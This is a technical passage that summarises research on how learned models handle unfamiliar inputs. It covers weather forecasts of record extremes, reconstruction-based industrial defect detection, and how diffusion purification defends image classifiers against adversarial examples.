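Since the loss determines the default, Kang and colleagues suggest choosing a loss whose default is a safe action. In their example, a system earns +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option, and the system chose the option with the highest predicted reward. With ten equally common classes, any fixed guess is right a tenth of the time and earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. Abstaining earns 0, so the default favours it. An ordinary classifier has no option to abstain, since the correct answer in its training data is always a class.

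On four datasets, the reward-predicting system abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while the ordinary classifier never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting system's advantage grew as the images became less familiar. It also came fairly close to a system that the researchers had calibrated on the unfamiliar test images. They don't present it as the best way to abstain, and it fails when predictions don't drift toward familiar answers, as with adversarial inputs.

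Unequal classes would also cause trouble. If 99% of parts are sound, always guessing "sound" earns 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95 on average, so the default is to approve the part. Under this scheme, abstaining would become the default only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 99.

### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather provides a large-scale test of how learned models handle conditions beyond anything in their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, a high-resolution model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. The AI models are GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. All three learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather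 that combines observations with a physics model.

A record was any value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and calendar month. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with each grid cell and time counted separately, so one heatwave could produce many records. The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on records at nearly all lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made). The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The researchers compared this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in training.

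Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

These errors are much smaller than they would be if the models had fully returned to a default. A model that had fallen back on the optimal constant would forecast average weather during a heatwave. In a later test with two-day forecasts, GraphCast's typical error on heat records was about 1.4°C. The dispute is over whether the models have a milder problem beyond their training range or none at all.

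### Why an ideal forecast looks too low

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) replied in *Beyond the record* that even an ideal forecast of the average would show growing errors on records. Suppose we measure temperature in standard deviations from normal, and each day's value is the sum of two independent Gaussian parts with equal variance. A forecaster can predict only one part, so half the variance is predictable. The best forecast under squared error is the predictable part, for the same reason that a denoiser returns an average.

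On days that turned out at +3, both parts were probably high, and since they vary equally, each contributed +1.5 on average. The forecasts for those days averaged +1.5, which is 1.5 too low. On days that turned out at +4, the forecasts averaged 2 too low. The shortfall grows in proportion to how extreme the outcome is, as in Zhang and colleagues' results. The forecast is still unbiased, in that when it is +1.5, the outcome averages +1.5.

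The forecast has no cap either, since it is +3 whenever the predictable part is +3. But it exceeds +3 only about once in 90,000 days, whereas the temperature does so about once in 740. If +3 were the old record, this ideal forecast would predict records about 120 times less often than they occur. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for any distribution, the average shortfall on outcomes above a threshold never shrinks as the threshold rises, provided the forecaster's information stays fixed.

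Zhang and colleagues knew about this problem, which statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. They also selected cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES was still more accurate.

Selection alone can't explain HRES's lead. Suppose HRES is also ideal but forecasts one possible future instead of the average. Its forecast is the predictable part plus a random draw for the rest. Because that draw is unrelated to what the atmosphere does, HRES would also average +1.5 on days that turn out at +3. The extra scatter would make its typical error larger than that of the averaged forecast. HRES would predict the right number of records, but it would not be more accurate on them. To be more accurate, it would need better information, a tendency to forecast extremes too readily, or a more favourable reference.

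There is evidence for the second. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares its lead author or a co-author with the original study's lead author, compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Aurora, judging all four against the same data for 2022. HRES forecast heat records 1.5 times as often as they occurred. It missed 47% of the records that occurred, and 65% of its record forecasts were false alarms. Aurora missed 73%, and 29% of its record forecasts were false alarms. For cold and wind, HRES forecast about the right number of records, so overforecasting can't explain its lead there.

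The ranking depended on how the researchers scored these errors. HRES generally led when they scored only the records that occurred, which leaves out false alarms. At longer lead times, it did worst on a score that covers all cases but can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. When the researchers assessed information and calibration separately, they found that all four models had roughly similar information about extremes and differed mostly in calibration.

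### What counts as the true temperature

ERA5 and HRES-fc0, the starting state of each HRES forecast, are both imperfect estimates of temperatures across the Earth. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed standard practice by judging the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against HRES-fc0. HRES still performed best when they used HRES-fc0 to judge both it and the versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather meant for operational use.

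Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the test for 2020 on a coarser grid. They used ERA5 to pick the records, then measured the errors of two-day forecasts against each reference:

| Records | HRES against ERA5 | AI models against ERA5 | HRES against HRES-fc0 | AI models against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42–1.48 | 0.87 | 1.40–1.49 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 1.91–2.26 | 1.25 | 1.69–1.70 |
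| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.50–1.60 | 1.16 | 1.43–1.53 |

For heat and cold, which kind of model performs better depends on the reference dataset, even when the forecasts and selected events are the same. Each kind does better against the reference most closely related to it. The references also differ in which events count as records. On this grid, ERA5 had 7,754 heat records and HRES-fc0 had 4,102, but only 2,548 appeared in both.

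HRES keeps its advantage on wind records with either reference, so the choice of reference doesn't explain that result. But in cases where an AI model and HRES had both forecast a wind record, the AI models were more accurate against ERA5, and the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed.

### Forecasts with probabilities

A forecast of the average can't express a small chance of a record. In the example above, a day with a forecast of +1.5 still has a 1.7% chance of exceeding +3. Newer AI systems produce an *ensemble*, a set of possible futures, and the share that exceed the old record gives the probability of a new one. This allows a fairer comparison with the European Centre's physics ensemble, because both produce the same kind of forecast.

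Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on 2022 weather over land, against records from 1979–2021. Their main score is calculated over every day but counts only the part of each forecast beyond the old record, so it includes both misses and false alarms. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI ensembles' two-day errors were 18–34% lower than the physics ensemble's for heat and 34–41% lower for cold. At ten days, they were 2–10% lower for heat and 9–17% lower for cold. For two-day wind forecasts, three of the AI ensembles had errors 16–19% lower than the physics ensemble's, but those of GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, were 29% higher. At longer lead times, two of the three lost their advantage on wind far beyond the old records.

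Most of the improvement on heat came from days when no record was set. For Google's WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the two-day gain came from assigning less probability to records that did not happen. On the heat records that did occur, its full forecasts were 3% worse than the physics ensemble's. Fewer false alarms are useful, but they are weak evidence that a model can predict unprecedented heat. The results for cold are stronger evidence. Far beyond the old records, all four systems had smaller errors than the physics ensemble on the cold extremes that occurred, and WeatherNext 2's were about half as large. Those results rest on 203 combinations of place and time, many from the same cold spells.

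With HRES-fc0 as the reference, the three systems trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics ensemble near the old heat records but mostly did better far beyond them. Very few cases lie that far out (21 for heat).

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for AI in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*. They tested WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast on a finer grid, with HRES-fc0 as the reference. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so its many misses did not come from an inability to reach new extremes. The corrected ensemble still scored worse than the AI models overall.

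When Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with ERA5, the two AI models' advantage over the physics ensemble depended on the score and the time of day. So they also used readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. Both AI models again beat the physics ensemble on record heat, but about half of the station records were hotter than any forecast in the AI models' ensembles.

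Later in 2026, Messori, Lau and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that physics models keep the advantage on record-breaking events. They call the evidence narrow, and their formal review excluded preprints. Zhang's group is now testing probabilistic AI models, according to Physics World.

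### Telling averaging from a failure to extrapolate

Averaging and a failure to extrapolate both make forecasts of extremes too mild, but for different reasons. Averaging depends on how much of the outcome is unpredictable, and it happens even with familiar inputs. The drift that Kang and colleagues describe depends on how unfamiliar the input is, so it could occur even if the outcome were fully predictable. A list of broken weather records doesn't separate the two, because a record outcome can follow a familiar input. The atmosphere two days before a record may look ordinary, and a local record may be normal weather somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar extremes in other regions.

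One way to look for a cap is to group cases by forecast instead of by outcome. If outcomes average +3 when the model forecasts +3, its forecasts are not too mild at that level. If the outcomes average +4 instead, the forecasts are too mild by more than averaging can explain. This check requires enough forecasts near +3, and a model with a hard cap at +2 would never make any.

A more direct test is to remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model. This doesn't change how predictable the weather is, so a large drop in accuracy on those events would show that the model depends heavily on having seen similar ones. Wessel and colleagues recommend such experiments and say that their own results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues cite one with an earlier AI weather model, FourCastNet, which forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training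 data included such storms. This is better evidence of a real limit than the growing errors on record-breaking events, though it concerns one model and one kind of storm.

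## When does comparing an input with its reconstruction reveal an anomaly?

Factory inspectors can use a model's tendency to produce familiar outputs to find defects, as long as they keep the original photograph. An engineer trains the model only on images of sound parts, so nobody has to collect examples of every possible defect. A program then compares each new photograph with the model's reconstruction and flags a likely defect wherever the difference between them is large.

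Suppose five neighbouring pixels in an image of a metal surface have brightness 50, 54, 20, 52 and 49, and the 20 is a scratch. If the model returns 51, 52, 51, 51 and 50, the residuals are 1, 2, 31, 1 and 1, and a threshold of 10 picks out the scratch. If the model instead reproduces the scratch as 22, the residual there is only 2, no larger than for ordinary grain, so the threshold misses it.

Real systems usually smooth the residual map before thresholding it. To score a whole image, Bauer suggests summing the map, or taking its maximum if the score should depend less on the defect's size.

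### The fixed-point condition

Bauer's requirement for a good reconstructor, introduced earlier, is

f(x) = x if and only if x ∈ M

where M is the set of normal images. An input that a function returns unchanged is a *fixed point*, so the normal images must be the model's fixed points, and its only ones.

A model that alters a normal image causes a false alarm, and one that leaves an abnormal image unchanged misses a defect. Ordinary autoencoder training penalises only errors on normal images, so it does not directly prevent misses. A network that copies every input would have a perfect training score but detect no anomalies. At the other extreme, a network that returns the same handwritten 7 for every input, as some did in the earlier copying experiment, would change every anomaly but also every normal image except that 7.

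To show where a defect is, the model must also change the defective pixels and no others. Bauer defines the defective pixels as the smallest set that would have to change to make the image normal. The replacement values don't have to be accurate. If the model had returned 80 for the scratched pixel, the residual of 60 would still have revealed the scratch, even though 80 is a poor estimate of the metal underneath.

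Bauer's own network learns to restore regions covered with foreign textures and leave the rest unchanged, so its training addresses both kinds of error. Bauer tested it on two standard benchmarks. *MVTec AD* has 5,354 images of objects and textures, with more than 70 types of defect such as scratches, dents and contamination. VisA covers another 12 kinds of product. The network distinguished defective images from normal ones with an AUROC of 99.9% on MVTec AD and 98.5% on VisA. A standard autoencoder reached only 63.0% and 54.9%, where 50% is chance.

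### Autoencoders that copy anomalies

Bouman and Heskes found that nonlinear networks can behave much like the linear autoencoder that returned (1000, 1000) unchanged. Far from the training data, a ReLU autoencoder computes a single linear function, as ReLU classifiers do, and can reproduce some inputs there almost perfectly. Autoencoders with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, mostly avoid this, but they can still reproduce anomalies that lie between two groups of normal examples.

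They also trained a convolutional autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, with a bottleneck of only two numbers. They then decoded many pairs of numbers into images and ran each image through the autoencoder. One image shared strokes with the training digits but didn't look like any of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47, so a detector using this error would have ranked the image as more normal than every training digit.

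A network with a two-number bottleneck can't learn to copy everything, but it can still copy particular anomalies. Preventing general copying, which some researchers blame for such failures, therefore does not rule them out. Bouman and Heskes had to search for this image, though, and the problem did not occur in every network. It depended on the chosen digits and the random starting weights, and sometimes it disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. They recommend searching any trained autoencoder for such images before relying on it, since tests on normal data can't reveal the problem.

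*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) explains copying between groups geometrically. Suppose normal examples come in two kinds, (t, 0, 0) and (0, t, 0), which form two lines in space. A linear autoencoder that reproduces both lines must also reproduce every sum of their points, and these sums fill the plane containing the lines. It therefore returns (3, 3, 0) unchanged, although the nearest normal example is 3 units away. It reconstructs (0, 0, 3), which lies outside the plane, as (0, 0, 0), so the error reveals that anomaly. A nonlinear network could learn to reproduce only the two lines, but ordinary training does not penalize it for reproducing the rest of the plane.

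The researchers repeated the experiment with 4s, 5s and 7s, using a bottleneck of nine numbers. The autoencoder reconstructed 8s badly, so they were easy to detect, but it reconstructed 1s well. To discourage good reconstructions of anomalies, the researchers distorted normal images and trained the network to produce outputs close to the clean image and far from the distorted one. They also trained a second autoencoder on the codes of the first. The full system reconstructed most 1s as something like 7s, which made them detectable. Its AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.866 for their copy of Bouman and Heskes' network, although the wider bottleneck alone raised the score to 0.893.

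### When normal detail gets lost

A model that is too restricted has the opposite problem and fails to reproduce normal variation. This causes false alarms and can make anomalies look more normal than normal images. Yamaç and colleagues trained several models on sharp photographs and tested whether their reconstruction errors could identify degraded ones. One was a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder whose training also forces its codes to follow a simple distribution. It lost fine detail in the sharp photographs, but strongly blurred ones had little fine detail to lose, and its squared error on them was almost nine times lower. Its average AUROC on blur was 0.133, which means it usually ranked a sharp photograph as more abnormal than a blurred one.

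An ordinary autoencoder in the same test copied sharp and blurred photographs almost equally well, and its AUROC on blur was 0.568, close to chance. Training with distorted images raised the AUROC to 0.889. *What do we learn?*, a study of autoencoders for detecting lung disease, had reported the same two kinds of failure in 2022, with models either reproducing abnormal patterns or returning blurred and misaligned images.

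Both also occur in *time series*, such as the readings from a server. In *Selective Denoising Diffusion Model for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Obata, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured reconstruction errors separately on normal and anomalous stretches. In a collection where every series has one anomaly, an ordinary diffusion model's error was only 2.1 times as large on anomalous stretches as on normal ones, because the model reconstructed both kinds badly. Its highest score fell inside the anomaly in 11% of series.

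They then trained the model with noise on only some of the points, which taught it to leave clean points unchanged, and they stopped adding noise at test time. The ratio rose to 13.9 and the success rate to 40%. But a high ratio doesn't guarantee good detection. A transformer model with a ratio of 10.3 found the anomaly in 20% of series, while another model with a ratio of 5.1 found it in 35%. The transformer had very low errors almost everywhere, and the researchers say that even a slightly misaligned peak in its reconstruction could cause a false alarm.

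### How a defect survives diffusion

Diffusion models can make much sharper repairs than classic autoencoders, but some of the defect often remains. *SurvAD* (Zhang, 2026) calls the remaining share the *leak* and derives a formula for it. Its main test model was DeCo-Diff, a diffusion model for industrial inspection that starts from a compressed version of the test image and normally repairs it in five steps.

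At each step, the model predicts a clean image and the program moves the current image, or *state*, part of the way toward it, as in the DDIM example earlier. The new state is therefore a mixture of the old state and the prediction. The strength of the defect mixes in the same proportions:

a(k+1) = ρ·a(k) + (1 − ρ)·ℓ(k)

Here a(k) is the strength of the defect in the state at step *k*, ℓ(k) is its strength in the model's prediction, and ρ is the new noise level divided by the old one. The formula is exact for any denoiser.

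Suppose the scratch starts at full strength (a = 1), ρ is 0.5, and the model's first prediction removes it completely (ℓ = 0). The next state, which the model receives as input, then contains the scratch at strength 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The final output is the last prediction, so a second perfect repair would remove the scratch completely. But if the model keeps 90% of the scratch at the second step, the output contains it at strength 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, even though the first prediction contained none.

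*Retention* is the share that the model keeps, ℓ(k)/a(k). Taking more steps would always leave less of the defect if retention never rose above its first value, but in DeCo-Diff it rose from 0.338 at the first of five steps to 0.954 at the last.

Zhang measured the leak on 395 synthetic anomalies pasted onto normal images and on 1,220 real defects. The predictions in the table use only the retention measured in five-step runs:

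| Steps | Synthetic, predicted | Synthetic, measured | Real, predicted | Real, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| 2 | 0.429 | 0.411 | 0.653 | 0.642 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.535 | 0.751 | 0.756 |
| 5 | 0.587 | 0.583 | 0.791 | 0.790 |
| 9 | 0.603 | 0.605 | 0.805 | 0.803 |

After the usual five steps, more than half of a typical synthetic anomaly and about four fifths of a typical real defect remain in the reconstruction. The figure for real defects is less certain because nobody has a photograph of the same part without its defect. Zhang instead compared each defective image with the most similar normal image available. Some of the difference between the two images is normal variation, which the model tends to keep, so the four-fifths figure may be too high.

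The predictions work because retention depends on the noise level and hardly at all on the number of steps taken to reach it. With very small steps, the recursion becomes what Zhang calls the *survival law*:

a_end = a_start · exp(−∫ (1 − r) d ln λ)

where *r* is the retention and λ is 1 divided by the noise level. If *r* stays constant, halving the noise multiplies the defect in the state by 2^−(1−r). This is 0.5 when the model keeps nothing, 0.71 when it keeps half, and 0.97 when it keeps 95%. The defect never shrinks faster than the noise does, unless the model overcorrects, and the last steps remove very little of it.

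Some of the rise in retention comes from the falling noise level, but most of the growth in DeCo-Diff's leak comes from a mismatch between training and testing called *exposure bias*. During training, the model receives artificially corrupted images, whereas at test time it receives states that its own earlier predictions helped produce. When Zhang measured retention on the states a perfect predictor would have produced, the calculated five-step leak was 0.390 instead of 0.583, so exposure bias accounts for 79% of the increase after the first step.

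The law also predicted the leak of three other diffusion models to within 0.025. It can't predict a new model's leak until someone measures the retention, which varies widely. In GLAD, another inspection model, synthetic anomalies retained only about 0.2 of their strength, and taking more steps barely changed this. The predictions for DeCo-Diff were also 0.03 to 0.09 too high when that model started from a lower noise level than usual.

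### Erasing the defect erases detail too

The survival law applies to normal details as well as defects. Wood grain, for example, also fades during reconstruction, and the program should ignore the residual this leaves. In a single step, DeCo-Diff removes about 41% of a real defect's strength and 16% of a normal detail's. Grain with two and a half times the contrast of a defect would therefore leave about the same residual as the defect.

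When the model takes one step instead of five, less of the anomaly carries over into the reconstruction, but the model also reproduces normal detail less accurately. Zhang scored the results by pixel average precision, which ranks every pixel as a separate case. On MVTec AD, using one step improved the score for metal grids by 3.1 percentage points but reduced it by about 22 points for both carpet and leather. Even using the correct answers to choose the best number of steps for each category raised the overall score only from 76.8% to 77.4%.

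Another idea is to repair only the defective region of the image. The score rose to 78.6% when Zhang gave the model the true outline of each defect, but was at best 72.7% when the model had to estimate the outline itself, because the estimate missed the defects that had leaked through.

Zhang improved the results somewhat by training the model on starting points like those it receives at test time, which reduced the leak from 0.583 to 0.454 and raised the score to 78.6%. Training it on the states it visited reduced the leak further, but damaged normal detail and scored lower. Zhang concludes that training cannot make the model remove defects without also losing normal details. The first result is a partial exception, since the leak fell by about a fifth with almost no increase in the error on normal detail. None of the ten changes to the path or the training scored above 78.7%, so the next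 thing to improve was the comparison itself.

### Learning how to compare

A plain residual between an input and its reconstruction has to be smoothed, or normal grain would cause too many false alarms. But smoothing also spreads the signal from a defect onto the normal surface around it. DeCo-Diff's residual flagged 48% of the normal pixels within eight pixels of a real defect, at a threshold that flagged only 1% of normal pixels farther away.

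Zhang therefore trained a small second network, the *comparator*, to score each pixel using the original image, the reconstruction and the residual together. Its training examples were normal images, some with synthetic anomalies pasted on, and DeCo-Diff's reconstructions of them. On MVTec AD, the normal images were ones that DeCo-Diff had not trained on, because it reproduces its own training images with unusually small errors that don't represent its errors on the normal parts of new images. Using unseen images improved the score by only about 0.4 points, which could be chance.

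Limiting how far the comparator could lower a pixel's score mattered more. The comparator can raise the score without limit, but it can at most halve the odds of a defect given by a rescaled version of the residual. Without this limit, overall performance fell to 75.2%, worse than using the residual alone. A faint defect that the model has partly repaired leaves a residual much like that of normal grain, and the unrestricted comparator learned to give both low scores.

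SurvAD, the complete detector, combines the comparator with the retrained model. It raised pixel average precision by 3.9 points to 80.7% on MVTec AD and by 2.5 points to 60.0% on VisA, while adding less than 2% to the running time. CostFilter-AD, an earlier method for refining the comparison, did about as well when Zhang applied it to DeCo-Diff, but it has about nine times as many trainable parameters.

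Most of the comparator's gain came from sharpening the outlines of defects that were already visible. On the original DeCo-Diff, it added 2.6 points in one run, but only 0.5 when Zhang left out the normal pixels close to defects. It also slightly improved detection of defect pixels whose residual was too small to stand out, raising the share detected from 75.1% to 77.4%.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

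Many of the strongest current detectors don't reconstruct pixels at all. They use the internal features that an image network computes, such as its responses to edges and textures. Dinomaly reconstructs these features, and PatchCore compares each patch of an image with stored features from normal patches. Zhang collected the following results, in percent, for detectors that use one model for all categories:

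| Detector | MVTec AD, image AUROC | MVTec AD, pixel average precision | VisA, image AUROC | VisA, pixel average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCo-Diff (pixels) | 99.2 | 76.8 | 96.1 | 57.5 |
| SurvAD (pixels) | 99.2 | 80.7 | 96.1 | 60.0 |
| Dinomaly (features) | 99.6 | 69.3 | 98.7 | 53.2 |
| INP-Former (features) | 99.7 | 71.0 | 98.9 | 51.2 |
| SwinAD (features) | 99.4 | 74.4 | 98.0 | 58.0 |
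| Dinomaly with CostFilter-AD (features) | 99.7 | 75.6 | 98.8 | 59.9 |

SurvAD is the best at outlining defects, but the feature-based detectors are better at deciding which images contain one. On VisA, INP-Former scores a normal image as more anomalous than a defective one in 1.1% of pairs, compared with 3.9% for SurvAD. Dinomaly with CostFilter-AD is also about seven times faster than SurvAD. A factory that only needs to remove faulty parts from the line would probably do better with a feature-based detector, while one that measures the size of each defect has a reason to reconstruct pixels.

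Most of these scores come from the detectors' own papers, whose test procedures differ. When Zhang followed Dinomaly's procedure, SurvAD's pixel scores were 80.6% on MVTec AD and 61.1% on VisA, so its lead in outlining defects doesn't depend on the test procedure. Methods that work with pixels can also do well on whole images. Bauer's reached 98.5% on VisA, although its task was easier because it learned a separate model for each category, with distracting backgrounds masked out where necessary.

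### Normal parts in the wrong combination

A bag of hardware with a missing screw may have no abnormal-looking pixels. Researchers call this kind of defect a *logical anomaly*. According to *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026), such anomalies break rules about the presence, number, position or combination of parts. *SGDB* (2026) gives the example of a tray with all the right utensils in the wrong order.

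Bauer acknowledges that a logical anomaly, such as a screw missing from a bag, may leave no residual. This is consistent with the fixed-point condition, because the image is not normal and an ideal reconstructor would change it. But Bauer's network learns to repair patches that clash with their surroundings, which it can do without counting screws. It can also be unclear which pixels to change. If a compartment should contain one pushpin but has two, removing either would make the image normal, so there is no single smallest set of defective pixels.

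High scores on MVTec AD are weak evidence that a method can detect logical anomalies, since most of the dataset's anomalies are scratches, dents and other visible damage. MVTec LOCO, a separate dataset of 3,644 images, contains both kinds, and its logical anomalies include missing and misplaced objects (*UniSLAD*, 2026). PatchCore's average AUROC on these logical anomalies is 74.0%, according to results collected in *CASCADE* (Kim, Im and Cho, 2026).

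A model that analyses the whole image can do better. *Set Features for Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes GCAD as a reconstruction method designed for logical anomalies. GCAD uses both local and global features and reaches 86.0%. *EfficientAD* (Batzner, 2024) combines a detector of local defects with an autoencoder that analyses the whole image, and reaches 86.8%. Both methods score at least 98% on juice bottles but only about 56% on bags of screws. The screws can lie in many positions, and a model that has learned to accept all of them may also accept a bag with the wrong contents.

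Results are worse on *VID-AD* (2026), a dataset of logical anomalies photographed against distracting backgrounds, in poor light or out of focus. A VAE scored 45.2% and AnoGAN, another early generative method, scored 49.4%, both slightly below chance. But PatchCore, which doesn't use reconstruction, scored 44.5%, so other approaches can fail here too.

Kim and colleagues check images against written rules instead of using the residual. They give a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, a list of rules such as "one pushpin per compartment" and have it check each rule separately. On plain photographs, the model's AUROC for MVTec LOCO's logical anomalies was 74.5%, about the same as PatchCore's. It rose to 93.2% when another program first coloured and numbered the objects or drew a measuring grid over them, and the same method reached 94.5% on VID-AD. The method needs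 only three normal images for reference, but someone has to write the rules, and checking one image against all of them takes about 72 seconds.

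## Does purification remove the attack or the evidence?

Factory inspectors compare a reconstruction with the original photograph to see what changed. Security engineers use similar reconstructions to protect image classifiers, but they usually give the classifier only the reconstruction and ignore how it differs from the original. They call this *purification* because it is meant to remove an attacker's changes.

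### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The change is usually so small that a person would barely notice it. Tests on CIFAR-10 typically let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) limited an ordinary attack to 4 levels, and it still fooled an unprotected classifier on every photograph they tried.

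One defence is *adversarial training*, which adds adversarial examples to the classifier's training data. It works best against the kinds of attack included in training. Purification cleans the inputs instead of changing the classifier, so in principle it doesn't depend on the kind of attack. Researchers judge purification by the classifier's accuracy with the purifier in place, both on unaltered images (*clean accuracy*) and on adversarial examples (*attacked accuracy*).

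### From MagNet to DiffPure

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) gives two reasons why classifiers fail on adversarial examples. Some inputs are far from all normal images, but the classifier has to choose a class anyway, as when a digit classifier is given a picture with no digit in it. Others are close to normal images, but the classifier generalises badly to them. Its defence therefore has a *detector* that rejects distant inputs and a *reformer*, an autoencoder that moves the remaining ones closer to normal images.

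Against attackers who didn't know about the defence, MagNet kept accuracy on handwritten digits above 99% for nine of ten attacks. When the attacker knew the reformer's parameters, every adversarial example in the test got past the defence. Meng and Chen responded by training several autoencoders and picking one at random, which brought accuracy back to 80% if the attacker couldn't predict the choice. Later in 2017, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* concluded that neither defence was robust.

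Defense-GAN (2018) used a generative adversarial network (GAN) as the purifier. A GAN contains a generator that turns lists of numbers into realistic images. To purify a picture with one, a program looks for the numbers that produce a similar image and gives that image to the classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, compared newer purifiers of this kind with a VAE and with their own method, DiffPure, on celebrity portraits. The classifier had to tell whether the person wore glasses:

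| Purifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99.43 | 0.00 |
| GAN, encoder and search | 99.37 | 26.37 |
| GAN, search only | 97.76 | 10.80 |
| GAN, encoder only | 93.95 | 75.00 |
| DiffPure, noise setting 0.4 | 93.87 | 89.47 |
| DiffPure, noise setting 0.5 | 93.77 | 90.63 |

The three purifiers with the highest clean accuracy gave the least protection. A likely reason is that a faithful reconstruction also reproduces the attack.

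DiffPure uses an existing diffusion model. It first mixes the input *x* with Gaussian noise ε:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

The noise setting *t** ranges from 0, which leaves the image unchanged, to 1, which turns it into almost pure static. As *t** rises, α falls from 1 toward 0. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues used settings between 0.075 and 0.15 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A setting of 0.1 corresponds to 100 steps of a 1,000-step schedule.

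### Choosing the noise level

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more and more alike. Their proof needs only some smoothness conditions, so noise also makes the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images more alike, even when nobody has attacked either.

We can calculate the trade-off for an imaginary image made of two numbers. One is −1 or +1 and determines the class. The other hardly varies among normal images (its standard deviation is 0.1), and an attacker has shifted it. Suppose the purifier adds noise of level σ and then uses an ideal diffusion model to draw one possible clean image. On average it keeps 0.01/(0.01 + σ²) of the attacker's shift, but it may also return the wrong class:

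| Noise level σ | Share of the attack left | Chance that the class changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | practically 0 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 22% |

Much of the attack remains if the purifier adds too little noise, but too much noise makes it turn an input of one class into another, which Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call a purification error. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes the same trade-off between removing an attack and keeping the image similar to the input.

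On CIFAR-10, raising DiffPure's noise setting from 0.075 to 0.1 increased accuracy under attack from 77.43% to 81.40% but reduced clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02%. At higher settings, clean accuracy kept falling and accuracy under attack eventually fell too. The best setting was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger test and also found that clean accuracy fell, but accuracy under attack kept rising with the noise, so it is uncertain where it peaks.

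Nguyen and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by using much more noise and pulling the image back toward the input while the model denoises it. Without this pull, the bamboo stick disappeared from a picture of a panda at a noise level of 4, and at 16 the panda was unrecognizable. With the pull, the picture remained clear at 16, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images hardly changed as the noise rose. But the pull has to stop before the last steps. When they kept it on to the end, accuracy on attacked images dropped almost to zero because the model had rebuilt the attack along with the picture.

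### How the early results fell

The 81.40% came from a test that approximated the effect of purification. Calculating that effect exactly takes a lot of memory, because the image passes through the network many times. Nie and colleagues also measured 70.64% for the same classifier and noise setting with a more demanding test. Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) lowered the figure to 46.84%. Li and colleagues list a similar decline, from 71.29% in the original paper to 51.13% in 2023 and 45.83% in their own test. Clean accuracy was about 90% throughout, so at the lowest figures the classifier was right about half as often under attack.

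*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) reports that a later evaluation of DiffPure gave only 16.8% accuracy under attack. The evaluation fixed the random noise that DiffPure adds, so the attacker could take it into account. A real attacker usually can't, so 16.8% is a poor forecast of accuracy in use. But it indicates that much of the remaining protection came from the noise being unpredictable, and relatively little from the purifier reliably undoing the attack. Researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness when they evaluate a defence.

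Keeping the purifier secret also gives limited protection. Wang and colleagues prepared attacks using one diffusion purifier and tried them on eight others, with changes of at most 4 levels. The attacks succeeded in 58% to 96% of cases, depending on the purifier. Against DiffPure, they succeeded in 63.6% of cases, compared with 6.0% for an attack designed without accounting for purification.

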